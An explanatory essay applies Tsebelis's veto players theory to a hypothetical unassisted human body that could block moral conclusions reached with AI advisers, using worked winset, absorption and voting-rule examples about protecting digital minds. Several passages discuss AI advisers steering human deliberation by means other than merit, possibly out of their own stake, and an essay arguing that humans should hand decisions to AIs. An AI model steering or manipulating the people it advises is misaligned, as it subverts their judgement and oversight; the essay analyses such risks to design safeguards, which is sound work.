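# Veto players theory and the status-quo bias of a human-only veto in long-term moral reflection

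## What would a human-only veto in moral reflection be, and why propose one?

A human-only veto is a possible safeguard for a future in which people rely on artificial intelligence to help them work out what is morally right. AI advisers would supply arguments and evidence, and a council or assembly would draw conclusions from them. A separate group of people, who deliberate and vote without help from AI, could block a conclusion before it took effect. This group might catch the mistake if the advisers had misled the council, but it might also block a correct conclusion.

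The political scientist George Tsebelis developed veto players theory to explain why some political systems change their policies less readily than others. The theory implies that adding a body that can veto changes may shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but can never enlarge it. Tsebelis was writing about governments, parties and legislatures, so applying the theory to moral reflection is an inference. The human-only veto is also hypothetical, and the philosophers who proposed a long period of moral reflection did not propose it as a safeguard.

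### The long reflection

In a 2018 interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the philosopher William MacAskill argued for a long period of moral reflection by pointing to past mistakes. Aristotle was morally serious and ahead of his age on many questions, yet he justified slavery by arguing that some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill thinks people alive today probably make equally deep mistakes, and a civilisation that spread to other stars would carry its mistakes along. He therefore proposed that humanity first cut the risk of extinction almost to zero, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, perhaps with 10 billion people debating it for 10,000 years. MacAskill compared this to choosing a career. Anyone would give that choice at least a few minutes' thought, and for a civilisation that may last billions of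 years, tens of thousands of years are the equivalent of those few minutes.

MacAskill called this period the long reflection. The philosopher Toby Ord took up the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), and a blog post, *Reading List Preview* (2022), reproduces the main passages. Ord guessed that "centuries (or more)" of reflection would be worthwhile before humanity committed to one vision of its future.

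Neither of them drew up a constitution for the reflection. Ord returned to the subject in a reply to Wei Dai (2026), whose post *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently too flawed to build very powerful technologies safely. Ord pictures the reflection as a continuation of the untidy process, through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, that has improved morality over the past three thousand years. Ordinary life and most new technology would carry on, and only radical choices would wait, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) or spreading humanity across the galaxy. Ord is also wary of attempts to formalise the process, because they might make it easier to get stuck. A standing body with a veto would formalise it, so Ord's version of the idea does not obviously support one.

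The economist Robin Hanson rejects the long reflection outright in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). A less sweeping objection, in the *Long reflection* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, is that making humanity safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and space settlement. The reflection was supposed to come before those decisions. If that is right, the reflection has no clear starting point, and any safeguard for it has to work while people are already making consequential choices.

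### Viatopia, and the place of AI advisers

MacAskill (2026) has since made the long reflection part of a broader goal, which he calls viatopia in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society can be expected to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He contrasts aiming for it with designing a utopia, which past generations have repeatedly got wrong, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together. More exactly, a footnote defines a viatopia as any society whose possible futures are worth at least 50 on average, weighted by probability, if a guarantee of the best feasible future is worth 100.

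MacAskill lists several conditions that might let a society steer itself well, including keeping many futures possible, arranging collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time, and making these arrangements hard to overturn. A veto could keep futures open by blocking an irreversible step, but using it to refuse a better argument year after year would be a failure of the deliberation that viatopia needs. In a comment on the essay, Dai doubted that the deliberative conditions can be met, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better and most lack the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well. People who deliberate without AI have the same limits, with no help in overcoming them.

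AI is relevant because moral philosophy is slow and difficult, and machines might do a great deal of it. In another interview from 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill suggested that AI systems should produce arguments, and perhaps create new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people kept the judgement of right and wrong or handed it over only gradually. MacAskill said that telling a capable system to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would close off humanity's options.

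Stefan Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, observes that expectations about AI have also shortened the proposed period, from MacAskill's 10,000 years to what some thinkers now believe might be weeks or months. They assume that AI will speed up moral thought along with every other kind. Torges thinks this conflates learning, meaning the acquisition of more accurate beliefs, which AI can speed up, with changes in what people value, which happen at a human pace.

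Ord meant the long reflection to happen before superintelligence, with the help of narrower tools like Wikipedia or theorem provers. The need for a human-only veto is much clearer in MacAskill's later setting, where the AI advisers may be far more capable than the people they advise.

### What there is to be afraid of

From here on, steering means moving people towards a conclusion, deliberately or not, by something other than its merits. A reader of Dai's post used arithmetic to illustrate how steering differs from help. A person is trying to factor a very long number, and a helper suggests a divisor, which the person tries and finds to work. The helper then hypnotises the person into believing that the factors are 2 and 2. The first act is help and the second is steering. Anyone can tell them apart by multiplying the factors together, but a moral argument offers no such check, which is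 why Dai counts plausible-sounding philosophical arguments, alongside flattery and hero worship, among the things that easily lead people astray.

An adviser can steer someone without bad intent. Another comment on the post asks whether a person learning the facts that bear on ethics should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. What the person learns first affects how they understand the rest. An adviser has to choose some order, and so influences the person, perhaps without either of them noticing. In a later interview, which Wiblin summarised, MacAskill favoured AI systems that help users reflect on their own values over systems that promote a particular moral view. That would remove the crudest kind of steering, but the adviser would still have to choose an order.

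Another fear, besides being led to false values, is being stuck with the values people have now. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises it in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that change their values in response to argument. A central worry in the essay is "locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans". The essay predicts that if humans kept control and AIs told them of a moral truth that clashed with their convictions, many would not believe it, and others would believe it but not care. A companion piece, *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), argues that settlers who had left for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, those who had left sixty years ago might have taken segregation, and those who left today might take factory farming.

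Anyone worried about false values will want changes to pass a test that the advisers cannot influence, while anyone worried about present values will want fewer such tests, especially tests set by people who hold those values. One commenter on Dai's post raises both worries. The commenter proposes tying future change to the values of humanity as of 2026, because a world that had come to embrace what people in 2026 hate would probably have fallen to some all-consuming ideology. The commenter then concedes that if earlier civilisations had done the same, they would have made the obedience of wives to husbands permanent.

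Both fears are about value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be revised. A society could lock in new values if it were steered into them, or its old values if it refused every change. A single refusal is not lock-in, because the change can be proposed again.

### The veto, and an example

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the news release from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails that Britain wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, checks by independent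 experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

The statement is about the safety of advanced AI systems, with elected governments in charge, and Burnham did not propose a veto over moral conclusions. The statement also leaves a gap, because control over AI systems does not protect anyone from being persuaded by them. A government could keep the power to switch off every AI system in the country and still freely adopt a moral view that those systems had talked it into.

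The human-only veto is meant to address that gap. It would let an unassisted body, made up of people who deliberate and vote without AI, block changes proposed through the assisted process, in which AI advisers inform deliberation. The status quo is whatever policy or principle stays in force if nobody agrees on a change. Others could overrule the unassisted body if it only gave advice, but a veto is binding, so the status quo stands if the body refuses a change.

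Suppose a council, working with AI advisers, concludes that digital minds (minds that run on computers) can suffer and have interests of their own. It proposes strong legal protection for them, such as a ban on deleting such a mind or altering it against its will. The law currently treats them as property. An elected legislature must ratify the proposal, and a body that works without AI assistance may block it.

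The council may be right, in which case present law permits a wrong that later generations will rank with slavery. Or the advisers may have steered the council. They have an apparent stake in the outcome, since some of them might count as digital minds themselves. The consequences could also be hard to undo if protection grew into political rights. Bentham's Bulldog, who favours such rights, expects digital minds to become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. The members of the unassisted body see the same proposal and arguments in either case, and must judge which case they are in without the tools that produced the arguments.

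### Two kinds of status-quo bias

Suppose the body blocks the proposal. Its members may have been attached to the existing law because it was familiar, or may have given more weight to the possible losses from change than to the possible gains. Either would be psychological status-quo bias, which better procedures or better-chosen members might reduce.

Structural status-quo bias is the advantage that a decision rule gives to existing arrangements, whatever the psychology of those who decide. Suppose the legislature wants legal protection for digital minds, the unassisted body does not, and any change in the law needs the consent of both. If the law doesn't already protect digital minds, the unassisted body will block protection. If it does, the legislature will block repeal. Opinions are the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because the starting points do. Tsebelis's theory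 deals with this structural kind of bias.

### What would count as progress

A bias towards existing arrangements matters most if some of the changes it stops are improvements. Moral progress means change towards better moral beliefs or practices, but people disagree about what counts as better. *Reading List Preview* points out that without some prior idea of what better morals look like, people can observe "moral motion" but cannot know whether it is progress.

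Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, if digital minds have a claim to protection, a body that blocks that protection has stopped progress even if nobody ever finds out. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, but they can still tell better from worse. *For A Deep Reflection* compares morality to beauty. Someone who thinks beauty is not objective can still believe that careful thought would help make the world more beautiful. On this kind of view, progress means moving towards what people would endorse after reflecting in a way they accept as sound.

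Ord worded the aim of the long reflection so that both camps could share it. The aim is to find the true answer about the best future, if moral questions have true answers; failing that, the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection; and if they would not converge, the best way to reconcile the remaining views. MacAskill's uncertainty shows why such hedging is useful. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he was sympathetic to realism but gave a 50 per cent probability to error theory, in effect the view that nothing matters. He argued that people can set that possibility aside when deciding what to do, because if nothing matters, no choice can be a mistake.

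The choice between realism and anti-realism affects what an unassisted body is for. For a realist, it is there to catch errors, and its value depends on how often it is right when the assisted process is wrong. An anti-realist may see its purpose differently. If slightly different ways of reflecting lead to different values, as one of Dai's commenters argued, a council with AI advisers and a body without them could reach opposite verdicts on digital minds even if neither had missed a fact. Torges's point about human pace might then count in the veto's favour, since the veto would give people whose values had not yet caught up with the arguments a say in whether to follow them. But those people could equally hold everyone else back until their values caught up.

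Suppose a society reflects on its values with the help of AI, and a body of people working without AI can refuse any change but impose none. The question is when the body's refusals would prevent that reflection from being steered, when they would block moral progress, and when a series of refusals, each meant only as a delay, would leave humanity with its present values permanently.

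## How does an added veto shrink the set of possible changes?

Part of the effect of an added veto doesn't depend on who is right about digital minds. When a change needs several bodies to agree, its chances depend on how many bodies there are, what each wants and what policy is already in force. Tsebelis's theory describes how these factors combine, using geometry simple enough to do on paper.

Scholars of comparative politics sorted countries into presidential and parliamentary systems, or into those with one legislative chamber and those with two, and disagreed about what difference each label made. To get past these disagreements, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, proposed comparing all countries by their capacity to change policy and identifying the veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional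 Analysis*, contrasts Greece, where a new law needs only a vote in Parliament, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president.

In the digital minds example, the legislature is a veto player because it must ratify any change. The council is one too if no proposal can reach the legislature without the council. The unassisted body would be a third. Real councils and legislatures decide by vote, which complicates matters, so it is easiest to start by treating each as one person with one opinion.

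### Ideal points and the winset

Suppose the only question is how much legal protection digital minds should have, and the possible answers lie along a line. Present law, which treats them as property, is at 0. Higher numbers mean more protection, and negative numbers mean owners could do things the law now forbids. Each player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best. The council's is 6 and the legislature's is 4.

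The theory normally assumes that a player prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its ideal point. The council's ideal point is 6 units from the status quo, so it will accept any policy between 0 and 12. It is indifferent between 0 and 12 themselves, which are equally far from its ideal point. In general, a player accepts everything between the status quo *q* and its mirror image on the far side of the ideal point *x*, which is at 2*x* − *q*. The legislature, at 4, will therefore accept anything between 0 and 8. *Veto Games* (Miller, 2000) uses the same construction to model bargaining between the US president and Congress.

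The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. When only the council and the legislature hold vetoes, it runs from 0 to 8, not counting the endpoints. The council would accept a law at 9, but the legislature would refuse because its ideal is 5 units from 9 and only 4 from present law. Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002), which sets out the full theory, describes the winset as the intersection of the restrictions each participant imposes.

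If the council could legislate alone, it would choose 6. Tsebelis (1995) points out that under a single decision maker, policy follows that person's ideal point and jumps if someone else takes over. If very persuasive advisers moved a council with sole authority from 6 to 11, the law would therefore move to 11. The legislature's consent already prevents this, because it will accept nothing beyond 8, so the case for an unassisted body rests on what it would add to the legislature's check.

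### Why another veto can never add an option

The central result of the theory takes two lines to prove:

1. Any change in the new winset is one that the council, the legislature and the unassisted body all prefer to the status quo.
2. The council and the legislature therefore both prefer it, so it was already in the old winset.

If *W* is the old winset and *A* is the set of changes the new player would accept, the new winset is *W* ∩ *A*, which cannot contain anything outside *W*. The winset of *n* + 1 players is therefore a subset of the winset of *n* players, which is the first proposition in Tsebelis's 1995 article.

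The proof doesn't rely on lines or distances, so it also holds for players with religious commitments or absolute prohibitions that can't be plotted on a chart. Moral views are often more like these than like budget figures. *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter in the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics* that shares its title with Tsebelis's book, points out that the basic result doesn't depend on the order in which players act, although predicting the policy actually chosen requires an account of that order. An Independent Institute review of Tsebelis's book traces the claim about the number of players to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

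Some added veto players have no effect, as Tsebelis acknowledged in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs* (2005), so the common shorthand "more veto players, more stability" is slightly too strong.

### Where the unassisted body stands

Whether the new veto has an effect depends on the new player's ideal point. In the table, the status quo stays at 0, the council at 6 and the legislature at 4, while the unassisted body's ideal point takes four different values.

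| Ideal point of the unassisted body | Changes it would accept | Winset with its veto |
|---|---|---|
| No such body | – | 0 to 8 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 | −2 to 0 | Empty |
| 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 8 |

If the body's preferred position is 5, it would accept everything the legislature accepts and more, so its veto changes nothing. If its preferred position is 1, it wants digital minds to have a little protection, perhaps a rule against gratuitous cruelty, and would accept up to twice as much as it wants. It would then veto any law from 4 to 6, even though the council and the legislature both prefer all of these to the present law.

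A body at −1 is closer to present law than any other player and wants only a small change, but in the opposite direction from the others, so no change satisfies all three players. A token measure at 0.1 fails, as does the small loosening that the body would like. The winset would still be empty even if AI advisers moved the council from 6 to 20. Tsebelis's 1995 article has a similar case, in which one of three players changes position and policy stays where it was, because the other two will not accept anything that player would now like.

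At 10, the unassisted body wants more protection than the council does. As long as all three want more protection than the law gives, the body's veto blocks no change that the council and the legislature would agree on. But if the law already stands at 7, the council and the legislature would both like to lower it a little, and without the body they could agree on anything between 5 and 7. The body would veto every one of those changes, because each would move the law further from 10.

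On a line, nothing can change if the status quo lies anywhere from the lowest ideal point to the highest, because no move will suit the players at both ends. With just the council and the legislature, this range runs from 4 to 6. Adding a body at 5 leaves the range unchanged, adding one at 1 or −1 extends it down to that point, and adding one at 10 extends it up to 10. With the body at −1, any law from −1 to 6 would stay in force, which is an example of structural status-quo bias.

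The effect of a veto also depends on how bad the players think the status quo is. In Miller's model, the president's veto has little or no influence if present policy is far from what the president wants, and constrains Congress severely if it is close. With the unassisted body again at 1, if the law were appalling, at −20, the council and the legislature could agree on anything up to 28. The body's veto would lower that limit only to 22, which would leave every player's ideal within reach. If the law were at 0.9, the veto would lower the limit from 7.1 to 1.1.

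It seems to follow that a human-only veto would rarely obstruct the correction of a wrong that people can recognise as terrible without AI. It would obstruct most where the unassisted members thought existing arrangements were about right. That is worrying because the moral mistakes that motivate the long reflection are ones that seem about right to the people making them, as slavery did to Aristotle.

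### Two moral questions at once

People who disagree about digital minds probably disagree about other things too. Suppose a second number measures the legal protection of farmed animals. Each proposal is then a point on a plane, with protection of digital minds on the horizontal axis and protection of farmed animals on the vertical axis. The status quo is at the origin, (0,0). A player now accepts any point inside the circle that is centred on the player's ideal and passes through the status quo.

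Suppose the council's ideal is (3,0), meaning protection for digital minds and no change for animals. Its circle has a radius of 3 and an area of 9π, or about 28.3. The legislature has the opposite priorities, with an ideal of (0,3) and a circle of the same size. The circles overlap in a narrow lens with its tips at (0,0) and (3,3). Each half of the lens is a quarter circle minus a right-angled triangle, so the whole area is 2 × (9π/4 − 9/2), or about 5.1. Requiring the legislature's consent therefore removes roughly four-fifths of the council's options. The remaining options are compromises that give some protection to both groups.

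The effect of adding the unassisted body depends on its ideal. If its ideal is (1.5,1.5), halfway between the other two, its circle covers the whole lens and the area stays at 5.1. If its ideal is (−1,−1), no change is acceptable to all three players, because every point in the lens has two positive coordinates, while every point this body would accept has coordinates with a negative sum. As on the line, a player who wants a small step backwards can stop two players who want large steps forward.

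Tsebelis measures policy stability, the difficulty of making significant changes to the status quo, by the size of the winset, and gives several reasons for doing so. A large winset contains more proposals that could replace present policy, so at least one of them is more likely to meet some outside constraint as well. If changing the law takes effort, players will not bother with a tiny improvement, so a small winset may in practice mean no change. Even if change takes no effort, a small winset permits only small changes. On the line, for example, adding a body at 1 would reduce the largest possible single reform from just under 8 units to just under 2.

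The size of the winset depends on the distance between players as well as their number. If the council stays at (3,0) and the legislature moves away from it along the line that joins their ideals, the winset's area shrinks from about 9.6 with the legislature at (1.5,1.5) to 5.1 at (0,3) and about 3.5 at (−3,6). Tsebelis's second proposition is that the winset never grows as two players move apart along the same line.

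As Tsebelis recalls, James Madison argued in the *Federalist Papers*, the essays defending the American constitution, that the more two legislative chambers differ, the less likely they are to join in "sinister combinations". The same argument would favour filling an unassisted body with people who think very differently from the council, since whatever misled one would be less likely to mislead the other. But the two would also find it harder to agree on a sound reform.

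Counting veto players can therefore be misleading. Ten new bodies with ideals between 4 and 6 on the original line would leave the winset at 0 to 8, but a single body at −1 would empty it. According to Tsebelis, having many veto players with large distances between them is sufficient for high policy stability but not necessary, so a system with few veto players may or may not change its policies easily.

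### Why some new players make no difference

Tsebelis says that existing veto players absorb a new one if they would already block every change it would block. In 1995 his absorption rule covered only a new player with exactly the same preferences as an existing one. In 2000 he extended it to any player whose ideal point lies in the Pareto set of the existing players, which is the set of policies that cannot be changed without making at least one of them worse off. If players' preferences depend only on a policy's distance from their ideal points, the Pareto set of two players is the straight line between their ideal points, and that of three players is the triangle with their ideal points at its corners.

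Tsebelis credits the proof to Macartan Humphreys. It shows that supposing the rule is false leads to a contradiction. Suppose three existing players all prefer some change, X, to the status quo, but a newcomer whose ideal lies inside the triangle formed by their ideals does not. A line runs from the status quo to X, and a second line crosses its midpoint at right angles. Anyone whose ideal is on X's side of the second line is closer to X and prefers it, and no one else does. The three existing players' ideals must therefore be on X's side, and the newcomer's must not be. But if all three corners of a triangle are on one side of a straight line, so is everything inside it, including the newcomer's ideal. This is a contradiction, so no such X exists. With more than two moral questions, the same argument works with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the second line.

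Algebra gives the same result for the example on the plane. Let (*x*, *y*) be a proposal. It is closer than the origin to the council's ideal of (3,0) when *x*² + *y*² < 6*x*, and closer to the legislature's ideal of (0,3) when *x*² + *y*² < 6*y*. Averaging the two inequalities gives *x*² + *y*² < 3*x* + 3*y*, which is the condition for a body at (1.5,1.5) to accept the proposal, so this body accepts any proposal that the other two accept.

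On the original line, the council and the legislature absorb a body at 5 but not a body at 10, although the two looked equally harmless in the table. A veto for the body at 5 makes no difference wherever the current law is, but a veto for the body at 10 matters once the law is above 6.

Tsebelis illustrates absorption with the French president's power to refuse to sign ordinances, a form of legislation issued by the government. When the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, that power makes no difference. When President François Mitterrand, a socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority passed the same measures through Parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. The president's legal power had not changed, but it now mattered because he and the majority were further apart on policy.

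Tsebelis (2002) compares institutions to shells, because the outcomes they produce depend on who occupies them. A human-only veto may therefore do less than people hope. In the theory, a veto's effect depends on the view its holders reach, not on whether they reached it without AI. If the members of an unassisted body deliberated in complete independence and arrived at 5, their veto would block only changes that the legislature would already have blocked.

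### How far the assumptions hold for moral questions

Tsebelis concedes in a note to the 1995 article that real legislators may care whether a policy is above or below their ideal as well as how far away it is, but adds that such complications would not affect the logic. This is right for the rule that a new veto never enlarges the winset, but absorption can fail when legislators care about direction. An unassisted body might have an ideal of 5 but believe that too much protection for digital minds is far more dangerous than too little, perhaps because protection might grow into political power that nobody could take back. It might then accept nothing above 6. Although its ideal lies between the legislature's and the council's, its veto would shrink the winset from 0–8 to 0–6. Anyone who fears irreversible mistakes has roughly this kind of preference, so an unassisted body might matter more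 often than the simple model suggests.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) points out that Tsebelis also assumes that each policy question has equal weight and that players make no side payments. If players cared about different questions, Ganghof notes, even a large number of them could easily agree on a change. An unassisted body that cared intensely about animals and only mildly about digital minds might accept a law it disliked on one subject in return for a law it wanted on the other. Tsebelis deliberately leaves out such bargains because if players can trade promises about future decisions, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to everyone and systematic analysis becomes impossible. Real assemblies do trade votes, though whether a body charged with guarding moral reflection should do so is a separate question.

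Veto player theory assumes fixed preferences, and of its assumptions this one fits moral reflection worst. Ganghof explains that veto player arguments are about what institutions do with people's existing preferences, not how institutions shape them. Yet the purpose of a long reflection is to change people's minds. If the unassisted body began at −1 and moved to 2 after years of argument, the winset would go from empty to everything between 0 and 4. The theory describes which changes are possible given what everyone thinks at one moment, but not how likely the body is to change its position.

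The veto itself could also change the other players' preferences. Legislators who would never have accepted a law at 9 might vote for it if they trusted the unassisted body to catch a serious mistake. The new veto would then indirectly enlarge the set of possible changes. This doesn't contradict the proof that an added veto can never enlarge the winset, because the proof holds the other players' preferences fixed. It describes the decision rule and doesn't predict how people will behave under it.

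### Possible changes and good ones

A non-empty winset makes change possible but does not guarantee it, a point Tsebelis adapts from a remark by the political scientist V. O. Key. A winset of 0 to 8 could lead to a law at 1, a law at 7 or no new law, depending partly on who makes the proposal. If the winset is empty, the status quo will remain as long as the players and their views stay the same.

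The theory also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. The council's ideal point is 6, and the winset is the same, whether its advisers persuaded it with sound arguments or flattered it into agreement. A veto from a body at 1 removes every law from 2 to 8. The same veto blocks progress if the best law is at 5, but prevents a mistake if the best law is at 1 and the council was steered.

Tsebelis did not consider it a defect that the theory doesn't judge whether policy stability is good. The 2000 article describes two groups of scholars who care about stability for opposite reasons. Many political scientists want governments to be able to respond when conditions change, while many economists want governments to be unable to tamper with rules people rely on. Tsebelis sides with neither group and argues that whether people want stability depends on whether they like the status quo.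 Tsebelis admits that this sounds trivial but is surprised by "how often people ignore this tautology". The 1995 article gives France before the revolution and South Africa under minority rule as cases where the capacity to change quickly was desirable. It adds that a commitment to leave things alone may be better where a country has established civil rights.

The same veto applies whether the council is right or wrong. Tsebelis argues that people who admire the American constitution, which promotes stability, should not blame Congress and the president when little gets done. Supporters of a human-only veto would have to accept a similar trade-off. A body at 1 could not stop the council's errors between 2 and 8 while letting through its discoveries in the same range, unless the body's own view moved when, and only when, the council was right.

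Tsebelis says in the 1995 article that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", since failing to agree sometimes leads to a worse result than the previous policy. If the unassisted body refuses to protect digital minds, the law stays the same, but its consequences may change as the number of digital minds grows. A rule that affected a few thousand of them when the council first made its proposal might affect billions by the time the council tried again.

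For his purposes, Tsebelis only needed to say that the value of stability depends on the value of what it preserves. Legislators usually have some opinion about the value of the status quo before they vote. But in a long reflection, the value of present arrangements is itself in dispute, and the council and the unassisted body would probably disagree about it for the same reasons they disagreed about the proposal.

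## When would an unassisted body make any difference?

An unassisted body makes a difference only if it would refuse a change that the council and the legislature both accept. The legislature at 4 and the council at 6 absorb a body at 5, so its veto neither prevents steering nor blocks any reform. A body at 1 would contribute only by refusing every law from 2 to 8.

The same refusals therefore make the body valuable as a safeguard and create its structural status-quo bias. Choosing more agreeable members, or telling them to defer in doubtful cases, would reduce both the safety and the bias. To get more safety with less bias, the members would have to refuse more often when advisers had steered the council and less often otherwise.

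Critics of second legislative chambers noticed a similar problem long ago. *Dreaming Double* (2012), a blog post on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's defence of such chambers, discusses the "mischievous-or-superfluous" argument that a second chamber is superfluous if it agrees with the first and mischievous if it disagrees. According to Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?*, Jeremy Bentham thought a second chamber redundant if it represented the same people as the first. The Abbé Sieyès, a constitutional thinker of the French Revolution, worried more about mischief. *Sieyès versus Bicameralism* describes his fear that impasses between two chambers would eventually open the way to despotism.

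But disagreement is mischievous only if the first chamber was right. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the American president's veto on the ground that Congress is fallible, whether or not the president is any wiser. He granted that a power to prevent bad laws can also prevent good ones. He accepted that loss because he thought American governments changed their laws far too often, so anything that preserved existing law would probably do more good than harm. Supporters of a human-only veto can use his point about fallibility, but they can't so easily use his presumption in favour of existing law, which a long reflection is meant to question.

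Hamilton also noticed that a veto can work without being used, because people with bad aims hold back when they expect opposition. A council might likewise drop a proposal that it expected the unassisted body to refuse. The body could therefore have a substantial effect even if it rarely refused anything. That effect could be harmful, since the council might also withhold a sound conclusion that it expected the body to reject.

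### What a refusal reveals

If the council proposes a law at 6 and the legislature agrees but the unassisted body refuses, the body's members may simply have different values. They may accept that digital minds suffer and still think a human society owes its first loyalty to living things.

The members may instead share the council's values but know less. Perhaps the evidence of suffering comes from an analysis of the minds' inner workings that nobody can follow without AI, and the members gave it little weight because they couldn't check it. Or they may know enough and disagree with the council only because no adviser has spent months persuading them.

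Madison drew a related distinction in *The Federalist 62* (1788) when he blamed many of America's troubles on the "heads rather than the hearts" of lawmakers. His remedy was a senate of older members with long terms, who would have time to learn what the lower house did not know. An unassisted body reverses that arrangement, because it has less help than the council it checks. This would be a poor design if most of the council's mistakes came from ignorance. It makes sense only if the advisers' influence is a greater danger than the loss of their knowledge.

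Someone outside the body who sees only the refusal can't tell which explanation is right. If preferences depend only on distance, a body that refuses a law at 6 and keeps the present law at 0 must be below 3. It could be at 2.9 or −5. Further votes would narrow the range, and accepting a law at 2, for instance, would place the body between 1 and 3. But votes would not show why the body holds its position, since a body that is at 1 because of its values votes exactly like one that is at 1 because it lacks information or has escaped steering.

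Asking the members for their reasons would help somewhat, but people often don't know what information they lack. Members who dislike the proposal for other reasons might also say they distrust the advisers, since guarding against steering is the body's official purpose. The council's account would be no more reliable, because a misled council could sincerely report that the unassisted members had failed to understand the argument.

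One test is to give the members the missing facts and see whether they change their minds. This works if human experts can verify the facts unaided. If the facts come only through the advisers, a change of mind could mean either that the members learned something or that the advisers steered them. A second unassisted body, chosen separately, would be a partial check. If both bodies refused, the refusal would be less likely to result from who happened to be chosen, but both might still lack the same information.

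### Why a body that votes is different from one person

So far the unassisted body has had a single opinion, but the members of a real one would disagree and vote. This makes little difference if there is one question, simple majority rule and an odd number of members. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that the majority then prefers whatever the median member prefers, provided preferences depend only on distance. A body whose median member is at 5 behaves like one person at 5.

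With two questions, such as the protection of digital minds and of farmed animals, usually no member can stand in for the rest, because different majorities want different things. Political scientists instead use the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. A median line is a straight line with no more than half the members' ideal points on either side. The yolk's centre is roughly the middle of the membership, and its radius, *r*, measures how far the members are from having a single agreed middle.

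If the status quo is at a distance *d* from the yolk's centre, every change that a majority prefers lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre, where *r* is the yolk's radius. On the line from the status quo through the centre, a majority prefers any point between the status quo and its mirror image in the median line that crosses at right angles. That median line must touch the yolk, so it is at most *d* + *r* from the status quo, and the mirror image is at most twice as far away, at 2*d* + 2*r*. Since the centre is *d* from the status quo, the mirror image is at most *d* + 2*r* beyond the centre. Miller shows that a majority can't go further from the centre in any other direction.

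Suppose a body has three members, with ideals at (3,2), (7,2) and (3,5) on the earlier plane of digital minds and farmed animals. For three members, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideals. Here its centre is (4,3) and its radius is 1. If present law is at (0,0), *d* is 5. One person with an ideal at (4,3) would accept any point less than 5 from it. The three members, voting by majority, would accept any point less than 3 from (4,3) and might accept some almost 7 from it.

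If the law were already at (4,3), one person with that ideal would refuse every change. But the members at (3,2) and (7,2) would both vote to move it to (4,2), which would weaken the protection of farmed animals and leave the law on digital minds unchanged. A body that votes by simple majority can therefore let through small changes that a single veto player at the same position would block. Tsebelis suggests this is why small changes to American healthcare were possible after President Clinton's ambitious plan failed.

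A large membership usually makes the yolk smaller. In simulations that Miller reports, groups of several hundred voters scattered at random had a yolk with about a quarter of the radius found in most small groups. But polarisation can make the yolk large even when there are many voters. In Miller's example, 435 voters form two clusters of 218 and 217. The yolk is large and lies against the inner edge of the bigger cluster, and if one voter changed sides, the yolk would move to the other cluster. In an unassisted body split that evenly, anyone who got a single member to change sides could move the position of the whole body.

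Control over membership matters for the same reason. Lageschulte and Nishimura (2026), in *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games*, model a group whose members can vote to exclude one another. Most members sit along a left-right line, and a few newcomers raise an issue that the line doesn't cover, as scientists might with an urgent problem. If the newcomers stay neutral between left and right, everyone on the line is better off without them, and a majority will vote them out. They can stay only by allying with one side. If an unassisted body chose its own members, the first people to take up the cause of digital minds might have to take a side in an older dispute to keep their seats.

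### How the voting rule changes the veto

A stricter voting rule makes a body with the same members block more changes. Suppose the unassisted body has nine members, with ideals at −1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on the original line, and present law is at 0. The council and the legislature could agree on anything between 0 and 8. We can find what the body will approve by counting down from the highest ideal until there are enough votes to pass a change. The last member counted is the hardest of these to satisfy, so that member determines how far the law can move.

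| Votes needed to approve a change | Ideal of the deciding member | Changes the body approves | Winset with all three players | Laws the body would never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 5 only |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 8 |
| 9 of 9 | −1 | None | Empty | −1 to 9 |

Everyone's opinion stays the same from row to row, and only the voting rule changes. Under simple majority rule, the other players absorb the body's veto, while a two-thirds rule removes the most protective laws. A unanimity rule allows no change, because it in effect makes each of the nine members a veto player.

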